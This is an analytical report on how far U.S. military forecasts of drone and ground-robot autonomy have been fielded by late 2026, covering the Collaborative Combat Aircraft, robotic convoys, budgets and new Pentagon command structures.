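The time saved depends on which step is slow. Suppose an analyst takes one minute to find a truck in a video, a commander takes five minutes to approve a strike, and the missile flies for 30 seconds. The whole process takes six and a half minutes. Software that finds the truck instantly saves one minute, or about 15%, while removing the approval saves five minutes.

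Planners who want speed therefore have a more direct reason to reduce the human role in the engagement decision than planners who want fewer staff. Once software has sped up everything around that decision, the human's part accounts for most of the remaining delay.

But a shorter cycle is useful only when a decision is needed quickly, as it is for a ship's missile defences. When a drone is watching a house, the commander may use the five minutes to find out who is inside. The Flight Plan's prediction that decisions will take billionths of a second does not show that most missions would benefit from that speed.

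### Lower costs

The cost argument follows partly from the staffing argument, because a service has to pay, train and house its people every year but can copy software cheaply. In 2011, the Department of Defense wanted affordability to count at least as much as schedule and technical performance when it judged unmanned systems (p. v).

Autonomy has its own costs. The U.S. Air Force expected personnel costs to "shift from operations, maintenance, and training to design and development" (p. 50). Some of the money saved on pilots would therefore go to engineers. Deptula's comparison counted only the pilots, not the new control stations and software that would replace them.

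Testing could be especially expensive. The Department of Defense warned that without new ways to check autonomous software, it would face either "extreme cost growth" or limits on what the services could field (p. 50). Testers can check a landing program against a fairly predictable set of runways, winds and faults, but it would be much harder to list everything a target-selection program might mistake for a truck full of soldiers.

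Automating routine flying is a better way to save money than automating the decision to fire. Pilots spend thousands of hours in transit and circling, while an operator may take a few minutes to approve a strike. Automating that approval would save very little in pay and would probably require the most expensive testing of any task.

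## How much of the planned autonomy has been fielded?

By December 2026, the American military had fielded much less autonomy than planners had expected, and mostly for flying. Many of its drones could take off, follow a route and land by themselves, but an Air Force crew still normally flew one Reaper at a time. The first robot "wingmen" for fighter jets were in production but not yet in service. Soldiers steered nearly all their ground robots by remote control, and the Army had cancelled its main attempt to build a robotic fighting vehicle.

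Planners often set a date for demonstrating a capability rather than for using it, and a demonstration is much easier. In the tables below, a capability counts as fielded only if ordinary units use it.

### Aircraft: forecasts and outcomes

| Forecast | Plan and date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better controls for flying several Predators or Reapers at once | Flight Plan: by September 2010 | Not normal practice |
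| One crew managing several drones in transit | FY2013-2038: 2017-2022 | Demonstrated, but not normal practice |
| Automatic take-off and landing for the Reaper | Flight Plan: demonstration by September 2010 | Fielded, after an Air Force crew first did it in August 2018 |
| An all-Reaper force, without Predators | Flight Plan: by fiscal 2016 | Done in March 2018 |
| A modular medium-sized drone with some ability as a wingman | Flight Plan: by 2020 | Not built |
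| Loyal wingmen | FY2013-2038: "beyond 2020"; RPA Vector: within 15 to 20 years of 2014 | In production and still in testing |
| Automatic target engagement | Flight Plan: fiscal 2025-2047 | Not a feature of the Reaper or the new wingmen; 21 years of the window remain |

Automatic landing came late to the Reaper, even though the technology was ready. The U.S. Air Force wanted to demonstrate it by the end of fiscal 2010 (p. 18). The drone's manufacturer, General Atomics, did so in 2012, but no Air Force crew landed a Reaper automatically until August 2018, nearly eight years after the target. Other American drones were landing themselves throughout this period. In 2013 the Department of Defense reported that they did it more accurately than people, with fewer accidents and less training (p. 16).

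The delay therefore had more to do with the Air Force than with the software. The Air Force had pilots trained to land a Reaper by hand, and it was fighting a war that left little time to change the aircraft. The Defense Science Board complained about this sort of neglect in 2012.

The retirement of the Predator is a useful comparison because it involved no new autonomy. The Air Force planned to fly only Reapers by fiscal 2016 and completed the change about a year and a half late. Its planners predicted the timing of this replacement much better than they predicted when either aircraft would be automated.

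Multi-aircraft control has made less progress. The Air Force had already flown some Predators this way when it wrote the Flight Plan, which is why the plan called for an "improved" version. Manufacturers have since demonstrated newer control stations, but the practice did not spread, and the basic Reaper crew remained one pilot and one sensor operator per aircraft. This is probably because the number of aircraft one operator can manage drops sharply once a target appears, and commanders send Reapers where they expect targets.

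The Air Force dropped the medium-sized drone earlier. Planners wanted a single airframe with interchangeable sensors and weapons and "the first level of loyal wingman" (p. 39). This design was supposed to shape the successor to the Reaper that the Air Force was then studying. In 2012 the service dropped the successor and kept buying Reapers. The Flight Plan had assumed that industry would deliver the technology in time and that the Air Force could afford its targets (p. 14), but the service never funded a test of the first assumption for this aircraft.

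### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The loyal wingman is the most important aircraft forecast that has nearly come true. The Flight Plan included the jobs that the Air Force later listed in the RPA Vector, as well as scouting, attacking other aircraft and self-defense. A larger version might follow a crewed transport as a sort of cargo train (p. 34).

The Air Force now calls its wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA. These jet-powered drones are designed to fly with crewed fighters such as the F-35, add to the fighters' sensors and weapons, and reduce the risk to their pilots. The service chose designs from General Atomics and Anduril in 2024. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October.

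In June 2026 the Air Force ordered General Atomics' and Anduril's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) into production, four months ahead of schedule, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). It expects to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. It has not disclosed the contracts' value or how many aircraft each company will build.

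Frank Kendall, who had approved two of the joint roadmaps, announced the figure of 1,000 drones in 2023, when he was Air Force secretary. He assumed two drones for each of 500 fighters. This is multi-aircraft control again, but now the person controlling the drones is also flying a fighter. The pilot can't steer two more aircraft by hand, so the drones have to do most of their own flying.

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A drone fired a missile over the Mojave Desert in California. The technology magazine New Atlas described the sequence in *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026). The drone's software searched for the target, locked on to it and worked out an intercept course. A human supervisor on the ground then gave the order to fire, and the software released the missile.

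In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), published by the Pentagon's media service, the Air Force says the decision to release any weapon is reserved "exclusively" for a human operator. General Dale White, who oversees the program, added that the drone can carry out the firing sequence by itself "within pilot-defined parameters". The person therefore sets limits beforehand and approves the shot, while the software searches, manoeuvres and carries out the firing sequence.

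This closely resembles the armed wingman that the department described in its FY2017-2042 roadmap. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the shot was at step 5, because a person had to approve it. On the 2011 roadmap's scale, it was at level 1, the same level as a shot from a Predator, although the Predator's crew did far more of the work.

The United States has no general ban on autonomous weapon release, although New Atlas cites one as the reason a human must order these drones to fire. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and fielding. The human order is therefore a rule of the program, and the Air Force could seek approval to change it.

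The test was also more limited than "live fire" suggests. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the missile was inert and the target was digital. The person giving the order was not flying a fighter at the time. The test was good evidence that an operator's command could reach the drone and that the drone could release a missile safely, but much weaker evidence that the software could tell an enemy aircraft from a friendly one in a crowded fight.

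The Air Force says the operator keeps command of the drone "at all times". This could be difficult in the kind of war the drones are meant for, against an enemy that jams radio links. A drone that must hold its fire because its link has failed may still be useful as a decoy or scout, but the crewed fighter will no longer be able to use the drone's missiles.

Testing has otherwise gone fairly well, with one serious setback. A General Atomics drone crashed earlier in 2026, and testing of that model stopped for a while before resuming, according to *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026), on the Canadian military news site 45eNord.ca. In November that model also fired its first missile, from an internal weapons bay, which helps it stay hidden from radar. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, notes that Turkey and Australia have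 made similar firings from drones of this type.

Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, reports that in September the Air Force was preparing to take its CCA drones to a large exercise for the first time. The Air Force hopes to have the first of these drones in operational service towards the end of the decade.

For fiscal 2027, the Air Force asked Congress for $996.5 million to start buying the aircraft, its first such request, and $1.37 billion for more research and development. Development was still under way when the Air Force ordered production, and research remains the larger part of the request.

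The software is the least settled part. The Air Force is buying it separately from the airframes and has a pool of six suppliers. Three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, are competing in the first of two six-month rounds, and the service plans to choose one main supplier by summer 2027. Military Times reported that the Air Force will pay a full licence fee only for software that gives its crews a useful combat capability. The government owns the underlying design standard, so it can move software from one company's drone to another's.

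The number of drones delivered will be a poor measure of how much autonomy the Air Force has fielded. The service ordered the aircraft about a year before it expects to know whose software will fly them. A later software update could also give the same drone more or less autonomy without visibly changing it.

The forecasts differ in accuracy. The Flight Plan's date of 2020 was too early by most of a decade. The RPA Vector gave a range of 15 to 20 years from 2014, or 2029 to 2034, which the Air Force may meet or beat slightly. The 2013 roadmap's "beyond 2020" will also turn out to be right, but any date after 2020 would fit it.

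### Ground vehicles: forecasts and outcomes

Congress set the boldest goal for ground vehicles in a law rather than a roadmap. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001 called for one-third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015.

The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, which wrote the Unmanned Ground Systems Roadmaps of 2009 and 2011, had less ambitious plans. It bought and supported the robots that troops used in Iraq and Afghanistan, mostly small remote-controlled machines for finding and disposing of bombs. Its planners wanted common interfaces so that a robot could take a new arm, camera or navigation system from a different maker. They expected autonomy to increase gradually, largely through such upgrades.

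In its 2013 joint roadmap, the Department of Defense wrote that most tactical ground robots still needed people to make their decisions, and that the autonomous ones needed "highly structured and predictable environments" (p. 69). It listed "fully autonomous, multirole platforms" among its long-term goals (p. 72). It also projected that ground robots would carry out armed reconnaissance and assaults, but gave no date (p. 24).

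The Army's *Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy* (2017) divided the work into three periods. Up to 2020, the Army would improve its bomb-disposal and route-clearing robots and begin automating ground resupply. From 2021 to 2030 it wanted fully automated convoys and unmanned combat vehicles. From 2031 to 2040 it would improve those combat vehicles and add autonomous cargo aircraft.

| Forecast | Plan and date | Position in December 2026 |
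|---|---|---|
| One-third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | Congress: by 2015 | Nowhere near |
| New programs of record for ground robots | FY2013-2038: from 2016 | Fielded, for bomb disposal and carrying loads; mostly remote-controlled |
| A Marine supply vehicle that plans its own route | FY2013-2038: limited assessment in 2016 | No regular fielding |
| A robot "wingman" for Marines, with human-like tactical behaviour | FY2013-2038: 2017-2022 | Not fielded |
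| Automated ground resupply | Army strategy: first steps by 2020 | Soldiers tried it; not standard equipment |
| Fully automated convoys | Army strategy: 2021-2030 | Prototypes |
| Unmanned combat vehicles | Army strategy: 2021-2030 | Army cancelled its main program in 2025 |
| Fully autonomous, multirole platforms | FY2013-2038: "beyond 2020" | Not fielded |

The second row describes a success. Most of the wartime ground robots had come from emergency purchases, and in 2013 the department had no established program to replace them (pp. 6-7). It expected such programs to bring new robots from 2016, and they did. Bomb-disposal teams received new standard robots, and infantry units began receiving a small wheeled vehicle to carry their equipment. But a person steers these machines most of the time, and the Army has largely failed to get the autonomy it had planned for them.

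### Robotic truck convoys

Supply convoys looked like an ideal first job for autonomous vehicles. They had been a frequent target of roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, the trucks used roads, and most of the work was following the vehicle in front. In January 2014, at Fort Hood, Texas, Army trucks fitted with extra sensors and computers drove themselves through intersections and past oncoming traffic and pedestrians.

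The Army then chose a simpler arrangement called leader-follower. A soldier drives the first truck, which passes its route to a line of driverless trucks behind it. The followers have to keep their distance and avoid obstacles, but the soldier picks the road and decides whether a bridge looks safe. If ten trucks would normally carry two soldiers each, a convoy with a crew only in the lead truck needs two people instead of twenty. (This leaves eighteen fewer people to change a tyre or fight off an ambush.)

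In 2018 the Army hired the truck maker Oshkosh to fit the system to its heavy supply trucks, and soldiers at Fort Polk, Louisiana, later tried out dozens of the modified trucks. The system did not become standard equipment. The Army turned to commercial self-driving software instead, and in 2024 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit hired three companies to build prototypes using the same type of truck.

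Ten years after the Fort Hood demonstration, the Army was again paying for prototypes. The 2017 strategy calls for fully automated convoys by 2030, which is still possible. But the simpler version, which was supposed to come first, has not become routine.

### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Army intended the Robotic Combat Vehicle to drive ahead of the crewed vehicles in an armoured force to find the enemy, draw fire and perhaps shoot. It originally planned light, medium and heavy versions.

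In a 2020 trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers riding in modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlled robots the Army had made from old troop carriers. Each robot needed two soldiers, one to drive it and one to operate its sensors and weapon. The trial moved the crew out of danger but did not make the crew smaller. The Army hoped that better navigation software would eventually let one soldier control several robots.

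In 2023 the Army narrowed the Robotic Combat Vehicle program to a single light vehicle and planned to equip the first unit in fiscal 2028. In spring 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to get rid of "outdated, redundant, and inefficient programs" and build up inexpensive drone swarms, according to Military Times' *SecDef wields axe to brass, HQs, formations to fashion leaner Army* (2025). The Army cancelled the program that year, before any regular unit had received a vehicle, and began looking for something cheaper.

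A large part of the objection was price, because the robot would have cost millions of dollars and a cheap drone could have destroyed it. But limited autonomy can also raise the price. A robot that needs two operators and a control vehicle nearby has to be good enough to justify them, which makes it more expensive. If one soldier could have controlled ten simple robots, losing a few would have mattered much less.

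### Why ground vehicles lagged

Software usually has less time to react to obstacles on the ground than in the air, because the ground has more of them. A Reaper drone circling at 100 knots covers about 50 metres a second, so if the nearest obstacle is five kilometres away, its software has about a minute and a half to respond. A truck driving at 40 miles an hour covers about 18 metres a second. If a ditch comes into view 30 metres ahead, the truck's software has less than two seconds to recognise it and brake.

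Deciding what to avoid is also harder for the truck's software than for an aircraft's. An aircraft can usually treat anything solid as an obstacle, but an off-road vehicle has to drive over and through some things. Tall grass can register as a wall on a laser sensor, and it may be harmless or may hide a rock. A puddle could be a few centimetres deep or deep enough to drown the engine. The vehicle hardly moves if the software avoids too much, and gets stuck if it avoids too little.

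A self-driving truck in a depot can stop whenever it is unsure, which an aircraft can't do. In an ambush, however, a truck that stops for everything it doesn't recognise is an easy target, and an enemy who knows this can halt the convoy by putting a piece of furniture in the road.

The 2013 roadmap describes the perception problem well. Designers built each ground robot for an assumed environment, and it often worked well there but failed when conditions changed (p. 87). The Department of Defense wanted robots to classify what their cameras saw, recognise that they had moved from, say, a street into a wood, and adjust how they interpreted their surroundings.

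In a chart in the same roadmap, Army researchers described a related limitation. Their robots mostly divided the world into areas they could or could not drive through, and did not recognise separate objects (p. 70). This may be enough for crossing a field, but a robot guarding a back door also needs to know what a door is and why somebody might come out of it. The researchers added that nobody could script every behaviour a robot would need.

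All of this is harder with people nearby, and a supply truck drives among cars for its whole journey. Even drones have difficulty sharing space. In 2013 the Army's Gray Eagle drone at Fort Hood needed special permission to cross a short stretch of shared airspace on its way to the training area. The Army used ground radars to watch for other aircraft and had the drone cross a road at a right angle to minimize its time above the cars (pp. 90-91).

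The U.S. Air Force encountered the same difference within a single aircraft, where taxiing among fuel trucks and mechanics seemed harder to automate than flying. The Flight Plan postponed automatic taxiing for the medium drone until the technology was mature enough to be safe, but set no such condition for automatic take-off and landing (p. 39).

Ground robots also have worse radio links than aircraft, because hills and buildings block the signal. They therefore need more autonomy, but it is also harder for a person to help when that autonomy fails.

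Money was another reason for the lag. The Department of Defense's five-year plan, published in 2013, allotted $21.7 billion to aircraft and $224 million to ground systems, or about $97 for every $1 (p. 3). These figures leave out the war funds that paid for running the ground robots, so the real gap was smaller. It was still large, since aircraft were allotted more than 100 times as much for research alone. Slow progress probably also discouraged investment, so the budget does not explain all of the lag.

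The sensors were also too expensive for small units. George Solhan of the Office of Naval Research complained that a small team of Marines could not depend on robots whose sensors cost hundreds of thousands of dollars (p. 69). An expensive sensor is easier to justify on a drone that watches an area for twenty hours, a job a crewed aircraft would struggle to do, than on a robotic truck, where the alternative is an ordinary truck and a driver.

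The department expected the car industry to help, since carmakers could spend far more on research (p. 88). That was a good prediction, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. But their operators choose the area, map it in detail and can suspend the service in bad weather. An army has much less control over these conditions, and an enemy may have destroyed part of the road since it was last mapped.

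### The Army's deadline of fiscal 2028

On 1 October 2026, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle signed a memorandum that sets the Army's most ambitious dates yet for ground autonomy. He told the service to give priority to buying and fielding several kinds of autonomous system no later than fiscal 2028, which ends on 30 September 2028. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) lists them:

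- artillery, rockets and missiles
- combat vehicles
- boats for resupply
- machines for breaching obstacles such as minefields
- systems for reconnaissance and finding targets
- drones and robots that work alongside crewed vehicles and aircraft

The memorandum also creates an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and a single office to buy the priority systems. Army staff must work out how to fit autonomous systems into at least six kinds of unit: aviation, armour, artillery, supply, engineering and training. Units that need drone and robotics specialists, both of which the Army already trains, will get positions for them. The day before, Hegseth had ordered preparations for a joint command for autonomous warfare, under the name Project Agincourt.

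The new Army command is partly a renaming of the Futures and Concepts Command, which General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's acting chief of staff, decided to redesign. That command had been active only since February, according to Defense Daily's *LaNeve Redesignates Army's FCC To Be New Futures and Autonomous Systems Command*. It came out of an October 2025 reorganisation, when the Army merged its original Futures Command into a larger headquarters. The people responsible for meeting the deadline will spend part of the available time reorganising again.

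LaNeve assigned experiments to the Army's corps, its largest field formations. According to MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026), I Corps will test an autonomous artillery battery and a company of autonomous boats. III Corps will test an armoured reconnaissance company, V Corps a company for breaching obstacles, and XVIII Airborne Corps companies of drones for surveillance and transport. The Eighth Army, in South Korea, will work on letting attack helicopter pilots control drones' sensors directly.

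The corps are supposed to use these experiments to recommend what the Army should adopt more widely, which leaves very little time. Unless the Army shifts funds from elsewhere, it must wait for money from the fiscal 2028 budget, which becomes available on 1 October 2027 at the earliest, a year before the deadline. When Military Times asked how the Army would pay for the changes, a spokesman had nothing to add to its press release.

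The Air Force and Army have been slow to field the autonomy they planned. The Air Force planned to demonstrate an automatic Reaper landing in 2010 but did not make one until 2018, even though it already owned the aircraft and the software already worked. The Army has been trying to automate supply trucks since at least 2014. It had also planned to field the Robotic Combat Vehicle in fiscal 2028, but it has cancelled that vehicle and now wants autonomous combat vehicles by the same date.

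There are some reasons to expect better this time. The Air Force awarded production contracts for its uncrewed wingmen early, which shows that the Pentagon can meet a date when it has money, competing companies and aircraft that already fly. Self-driving software has improved greatly since 2014. Ground robots have also become common in Ukraine, although people mostly steer them remotely. A single buying office might avoid some of the delays caused by splitting decisions among several offices.

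The six kinds of system are unlikely to arrive at the same time. Reconnaissance drones and drone-helicopter teaming are the most likely to arrive, because the Army has drones and some Apache crews can already control them. Boats operate in open water, and the Army has tested a rocket launcher that can drive without a crew. A breaching machine labeled autonomous could be useful even if soldiers controlled it remotely, because it works slowly and they usually know exactly where the obstacle is.

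That loophole applies to the whole list. National Law Review's summary of the memorandum lists autonomous fires, combat vehicles, breaching systems and other systems, but "autonomous" could cover anything from a remote-controlled bulldozer to a vehicle that finds its own way across a battlefield. "Fielded" could mean equipment for every armoured brigade or a few prototypes in one company.

The Army has a reasonable chance of meeting the deadline for most of the list if a few prototypes are enough. It is unlikely to have autonomous systems in regular use across six kinds of unit by September 2028. Combat vehicles are the least likely to be in use by then, because they need off-road perception that earlier programs failed to achieve, and the Army has about two years to choose a vehicle, test it and teach soldiers to trust it.

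## How do roadmaps affect what armed forces buy?

Roadmaps seem to have had fairly little influence on what the American armed forces buy. They can steer laboratories and companies towards a technology, but a purchase also requires a formal requirement, a budget line and money from Congress, and the roadmap writers controlled none of these. For fiscal 2014, the Pentagon requested 44% less for unmanned systems than it had forecast in its 2011 roadmap. Since 2023, its leaders have increasingly ordered purchases directly, and they have written much less than the roadmap writers did about which decisions people should keep making.

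### From a roadmap to a program of record

The Department of Defense wanted its 2011 roadmap to "help shape military Service investments" (p. 1) and hoped its 2013 roadmap would shape spending by both the services and industry (p. 2). Both times it singled out independent research and development, which a company chooses and funds with its own money. Defence contractors can charge much of this cost to the government as overhead on their contracts, so a roadmap may influence some public spending that has no budget line of its own.

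That is still a long way from a purchase. The portable robot that soldiers could send to watch a back door would have to go through something like this:

1. An Army laboratory builds an experimental robot. A roadmap that calls for such robots helps the laboratory to defend its budget.
2. A company reads the same roadmap and spends its own money on a sturdier version, betting that the Army will order some.
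3. The Army writes a requirement, because its soldiers cannot safely see the far side of a building.
4. The Army finds room in its spending plan, the defense secretary's staff review the plan, the president sends a budget request to Congress, and Congress appropriates the money.
5. The robot becomes a program of record, with an approved requirement and its own budget line.

The robot could be rejected at any of these steps. The requirement is to see the back door, and a small drone or a camera on a pole might do that more cheaply. In 2013 the Department of Defense wrote that the joint force had "no requirements for unmanned systems" as such, only needs that unmanned systems sometimes met better than crewed ones (p. 20). It added that unmanned systems "do not get special consideration" (p. 22).

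At the time, a council of senior officers compared joint requirements on cost, schedule and performance. The heads of the regional and specialist commands also sent in yearly lists of what they lacked. The department called these lists an important input to the services' spending plans (p. 22) and gave the roadmap no comparable role.

Commanders at war could skip most of the buying process by declaring an urgent need. Many of the drones and ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan arrived this way. In its 2011 roadmap, the Department of Defense admitted that these machines had skipped the usual review of how systems would work together, and that nobody had fully considered whether they would be affordable in the long run (p. 15). The department then had to decide which ones to keep as lasting programs. The roadmap came after these purchases, so a match between a roadmap and the inventory is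 poor evidence that the roadmap caused the purchases.

### Did the money follow the vision?

Comparing the 2011 edition's forecast for fiscal 2014 (p. 13) with the president's actual request for that year in the 2013 edition (p. 3) gives a rough test.

| Domain | Forecast in the 2011 edition ($ million) | Request in the 2013 edition ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 6,381.2 | 3,775.9 | −41% |
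| Ground | 826.8 | 13.0 | −98% |
| Maritime | 160.9 | 330.2 | +105% |
| Total | 7,368.9 | 4,119.1 | −44% |

Part of the drop in the ground figure comes from accounting, because the 2013 figures leave out the war fund that paid for running the robots. But even without running costs in either column, the money for developing and buying ground robots drops from about $585 million to $13 million.

Most of the maritime increase is also in running costs, which rise from $4 million in the forecast to $163.4 million in the request. This suggests the two editions counted different things. Research and purchases together rise by only about 6%.

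Funding did not closely match the stated vision of air, ground and sea machines working together, because nearly all of it was for aircraft. Of this aircraft funding, $1,189.4 million was for research and development, $1,505.5 million for purchases and $1,080.9 million for running costs. The Department of Defense expected to spend mainly on modernising what it had, with "many future projects being deferred" (p. 5).

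The timing was awkward as well. Planned research spending on all unmanned systems peaked at about $1.75 billion in fiscal 2015 and fell by a third by fiscal 2018, just as the roadmap's middle period for autonomy was beginning. (Neither table has a line for autonomy, and laboratories may have paid for some of that work from other accounts.)

Budget politics explains much of this, since the wars were winding down and Congress had capped defence spending. But despite the roadmap, the department cut research and purchases of unmanned aircraft by a third between its 2013 and 2014 budget requests, while its overall request, excluding war costs, stayed about the same.

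### UCLASS, the strike drone that became a tanker

The Navy's plan for an armed drone on aircraft carriers, the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike system (UCLASS), is a good example of a vision that did not prevail. In the fictional Norachi scene in the Department of Defense's 2013 roadmap, UCLASS flies from the USS Abraham Lincoln to watch the coast, ready to attack (p. 12).

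This looked plausible. An experimental Navy drone, the X-47B, had landed itself on a carrier at sea in July 2013, and four companies were working on UCLASS designs under Navy contracts.

But officials could not agree on what UCLASS was for. In December 2012, a year before the roadmap came out, the requirements council had steered the Navy towards a cheaper aircraft that would mostly do surveillance, with some light strikes, in places where it was unlikely to be shot down. Norachi has surface-to-air missiles and modern fighters (p. 11), so this version could have patrolled offshore but would have struggled over the country. Some members of Congress wanted a stealthy bomber that could get through such defences. Such a bomber costs more, and designing for stealth and a heavy bomb load usually reduces the time an aircraft can stay in the air.

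The argument held up the competition until February 2016, when the Pentagon dropped UCLASS from its budget request and asked for a drone tanker instead. By then, the Navy's more pressing problem was that its fighters were using perhaps a fifth or more of their flights to refuel one another. Boeing won the contract in 2018, and its prototype, a forerunner of the MQ-25 Stingray, first passed fuel to a Navy fighter in June 2021.

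When the Navy replaced UCLASS with a tanker, it kept the autonomy for flying and landing but dropped the strike mission. This probably wasn't a retreat from armed autonomy, since the dispute over UCLASS was about cost, range and stealth, and the Navy had not proposed that the aircraft should pick its own targets.

### What Congress's auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, warned for years that the Pentagon's roadmaps were not really plans. In 2004 it found that neither the 2002 drone roadmap nor any other document amounted to a comprehensive strategy for making the services' drones complement one another. The task force that produced the roadmap could advise, but had little authority to enforce it. In 2008 GAO found that the Pentagon still had no such strategy.

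The next year GAO examined ten drone programs and found that their combined development costs had grown by more than $3 billion, or 37%. The services mostly ran separate programs even where their needs were similar, but the Marine Corps bought the Army's Shadow drone and avoided the cost of developing its own.

GAO also objected to how the Navy was managing UCLASS. In September 2013 it reported that the Navy planned to spend about $3.7 billion to develop and field the first aircraft by 2020, but would not hold the formal review that normally starts development until that year. In 2022 GAO found that the Navy planned to spend more than $4 billion on crewless vessels over five years without having worked out the full cost.

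These audits all found that the planners lacked authority. They could describe a common drone for the Army and the Air Force, but they couldn't stop either service from building its own. The Navy has since described a similar problem of its own. When the Department of the Navy (2026) appointed a single manager for its robotic systems in August, it said it was correcting "years of fragmented requirements, resourcing, and acquisition practices".

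### Replicator and the turn to direct orders

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, took a much more direct approach than a roadmap with an initiative called Replicator. She set a target of several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles within two years, to keep pace with China. Replicator was not a new program of record, and it mostly sped up work on machines already in development.

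Replicator's funding was less definite than its target. Three months after the announcement, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described the funding as uncertain and the details as vague. The program eventually had about $1 billion over two years. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Innovation Fact Sheet August 2024* (2024), officials said it was on track to deliver "multiple thousands" by August 2025, but by that month it had delivered hundreds.

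An order from the Pentagon's second most senior official also failed to produce the drones on time. But everyone could see that the deadline had been missed, which would be impossible with a goal dated "beyond 2020".

Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, has issued many more orders of this kind. He directed the Army to put unmanned systems in every division by the end of 2026 (Department of Defense, 2025). In July 2025 he ordered that every squad have cheap, expendable drones by the same date, with priority for units in the Indo-Pacific, according to Defence Blog's *Pentagon orders rapid drone build-up*. The services had 60 days to find existing programs that drones could replace at lower cost or with greater effect. In August he ordered the department to abolish the joint process for reviewing requirements.

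This reversed the 2013 principle. Under the old rules, a squad that could not see behind a building had a need, and a drone was one possible way to meet it. Now every squad is ordered to have drones first and then finds out what they are useful for. The war in Ukraine makes that a reasonable bet for small, cheap machines, which an army can replace if it guesses wrong, but it would be a much worse way to choose a ship.

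Hegseth's memorandum of 29 June 2026 gave one official most of the authority that GAO had found missing 22 years earlier. The Department of War's new portfolio manager for unmanned systems approves each program's move from one stage to the next, can redirect funds within the limits of the law, and decides when a system is ready for mass production. A roadmap office could only have recommended such decisions, but the services have to carry out the manager's. The deputy secretary settles disputes over budgets.

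The manager still depends on Congress for money. According to The Cipher Brief, the 2026 request for autonomous warfare was higher than the entire $52.8 billion request for the Marine Corps. The autonomous warfare request was at least twelve times the fiscal 2014 request for all unmanned systems, without adjusting for inflation, though the two requests don't cover quite the same things.

A request of that size probably depends on the extra $350 billion the administration hoped to get through a separate budget procedure. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reported that the committee left that money out of its defence bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended more money for drones and other priorities, but warned that "one-time infusions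 of cash" would not be enough.

### Project Agincourt

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new four-star headquarters, and Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare for it. He complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026).

Hegseth put the portfolio manager's office in charge of the project, with Owen West, a Marine veteran and former energy trader, as chief executive. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who had led unmanned-systems development for his force, became chief operating officer.

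The project is also meant to test a new way of buying, which Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition". Military units, engineers and companies would work on a machine together, try it in realistic exercises and sometimes in combat, and change it quickly. Commanders in the field would have more say over spending. According to MeriTalk, West and Strasiser wrote in a letter of 19 October that the department would expand or cut systems based on "competitions, exercises and combat performance". They also want each regional command to choose its own mix of systems, since a force in the Pacific may need different machines from one in Europe.

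This changes what a company needs to invest in. In 2013 it could read the roadmap, pick a technology and wait for a requirement, possibly for years. Under warfighting acquisition it needs a working machine that a unit likes. The services will keep most of the money and contracts, according to National Law Review, so a machine that wins its trials may still have to wait for a service to buy it. The letter does not give a date for the first trials.

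Hegseth wants the new Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like authorities" similar to those of Special Operations Command. Normally the services recruit, train and equip forces, and the combatant commands use them to fight. Special Operations Command is the main exception, because it has its own budget and buys some of its own equipment.

Senators had proposed something similar in June, a combatant command for robot warfare led by a four-star general. The Armed Services Committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Hegseth's June memorandum followed about three weeks later (Inside Unmanned Systems, *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar*).

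The senators' version, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, would have its own budget line, units from each service, dedicated career paths and authority over operational tests. National Law Review considers it close to Hegseth's plan but with less power to buy. Only the Senate committee's bill includes it, so it may be dropped in negotiations with the House. If it becomes law, a later defense secretary could not undo it with a memo.

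It is not entirely clear how much Hegseth needs Congress. Vincent reported that a new combatant command requires legislation. According to National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress, as happened with Space Command in 2019, but the commander needs Senate confirmation and the special buying powers may need a new law. West and Strasiser seem to have prepared for a refusal. Their memo of 30 November, which Vincent reported on 2 December, says that without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

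Their deadlines are short:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Guidance to the armed forces on setting up the command, and instructions to the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Talks with Congress about the command's buying powers and service-like authorities |
| 7 January 2027 | The Pentagon's choice of commander goes to the president |
| 1 October 2027 | The command begins initial operation |

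A command can open on time with a general and a staff even if no unit has new machines. The Army's own deadline for fielding autonomous systems is a year later, at the end of fiscal 2028.

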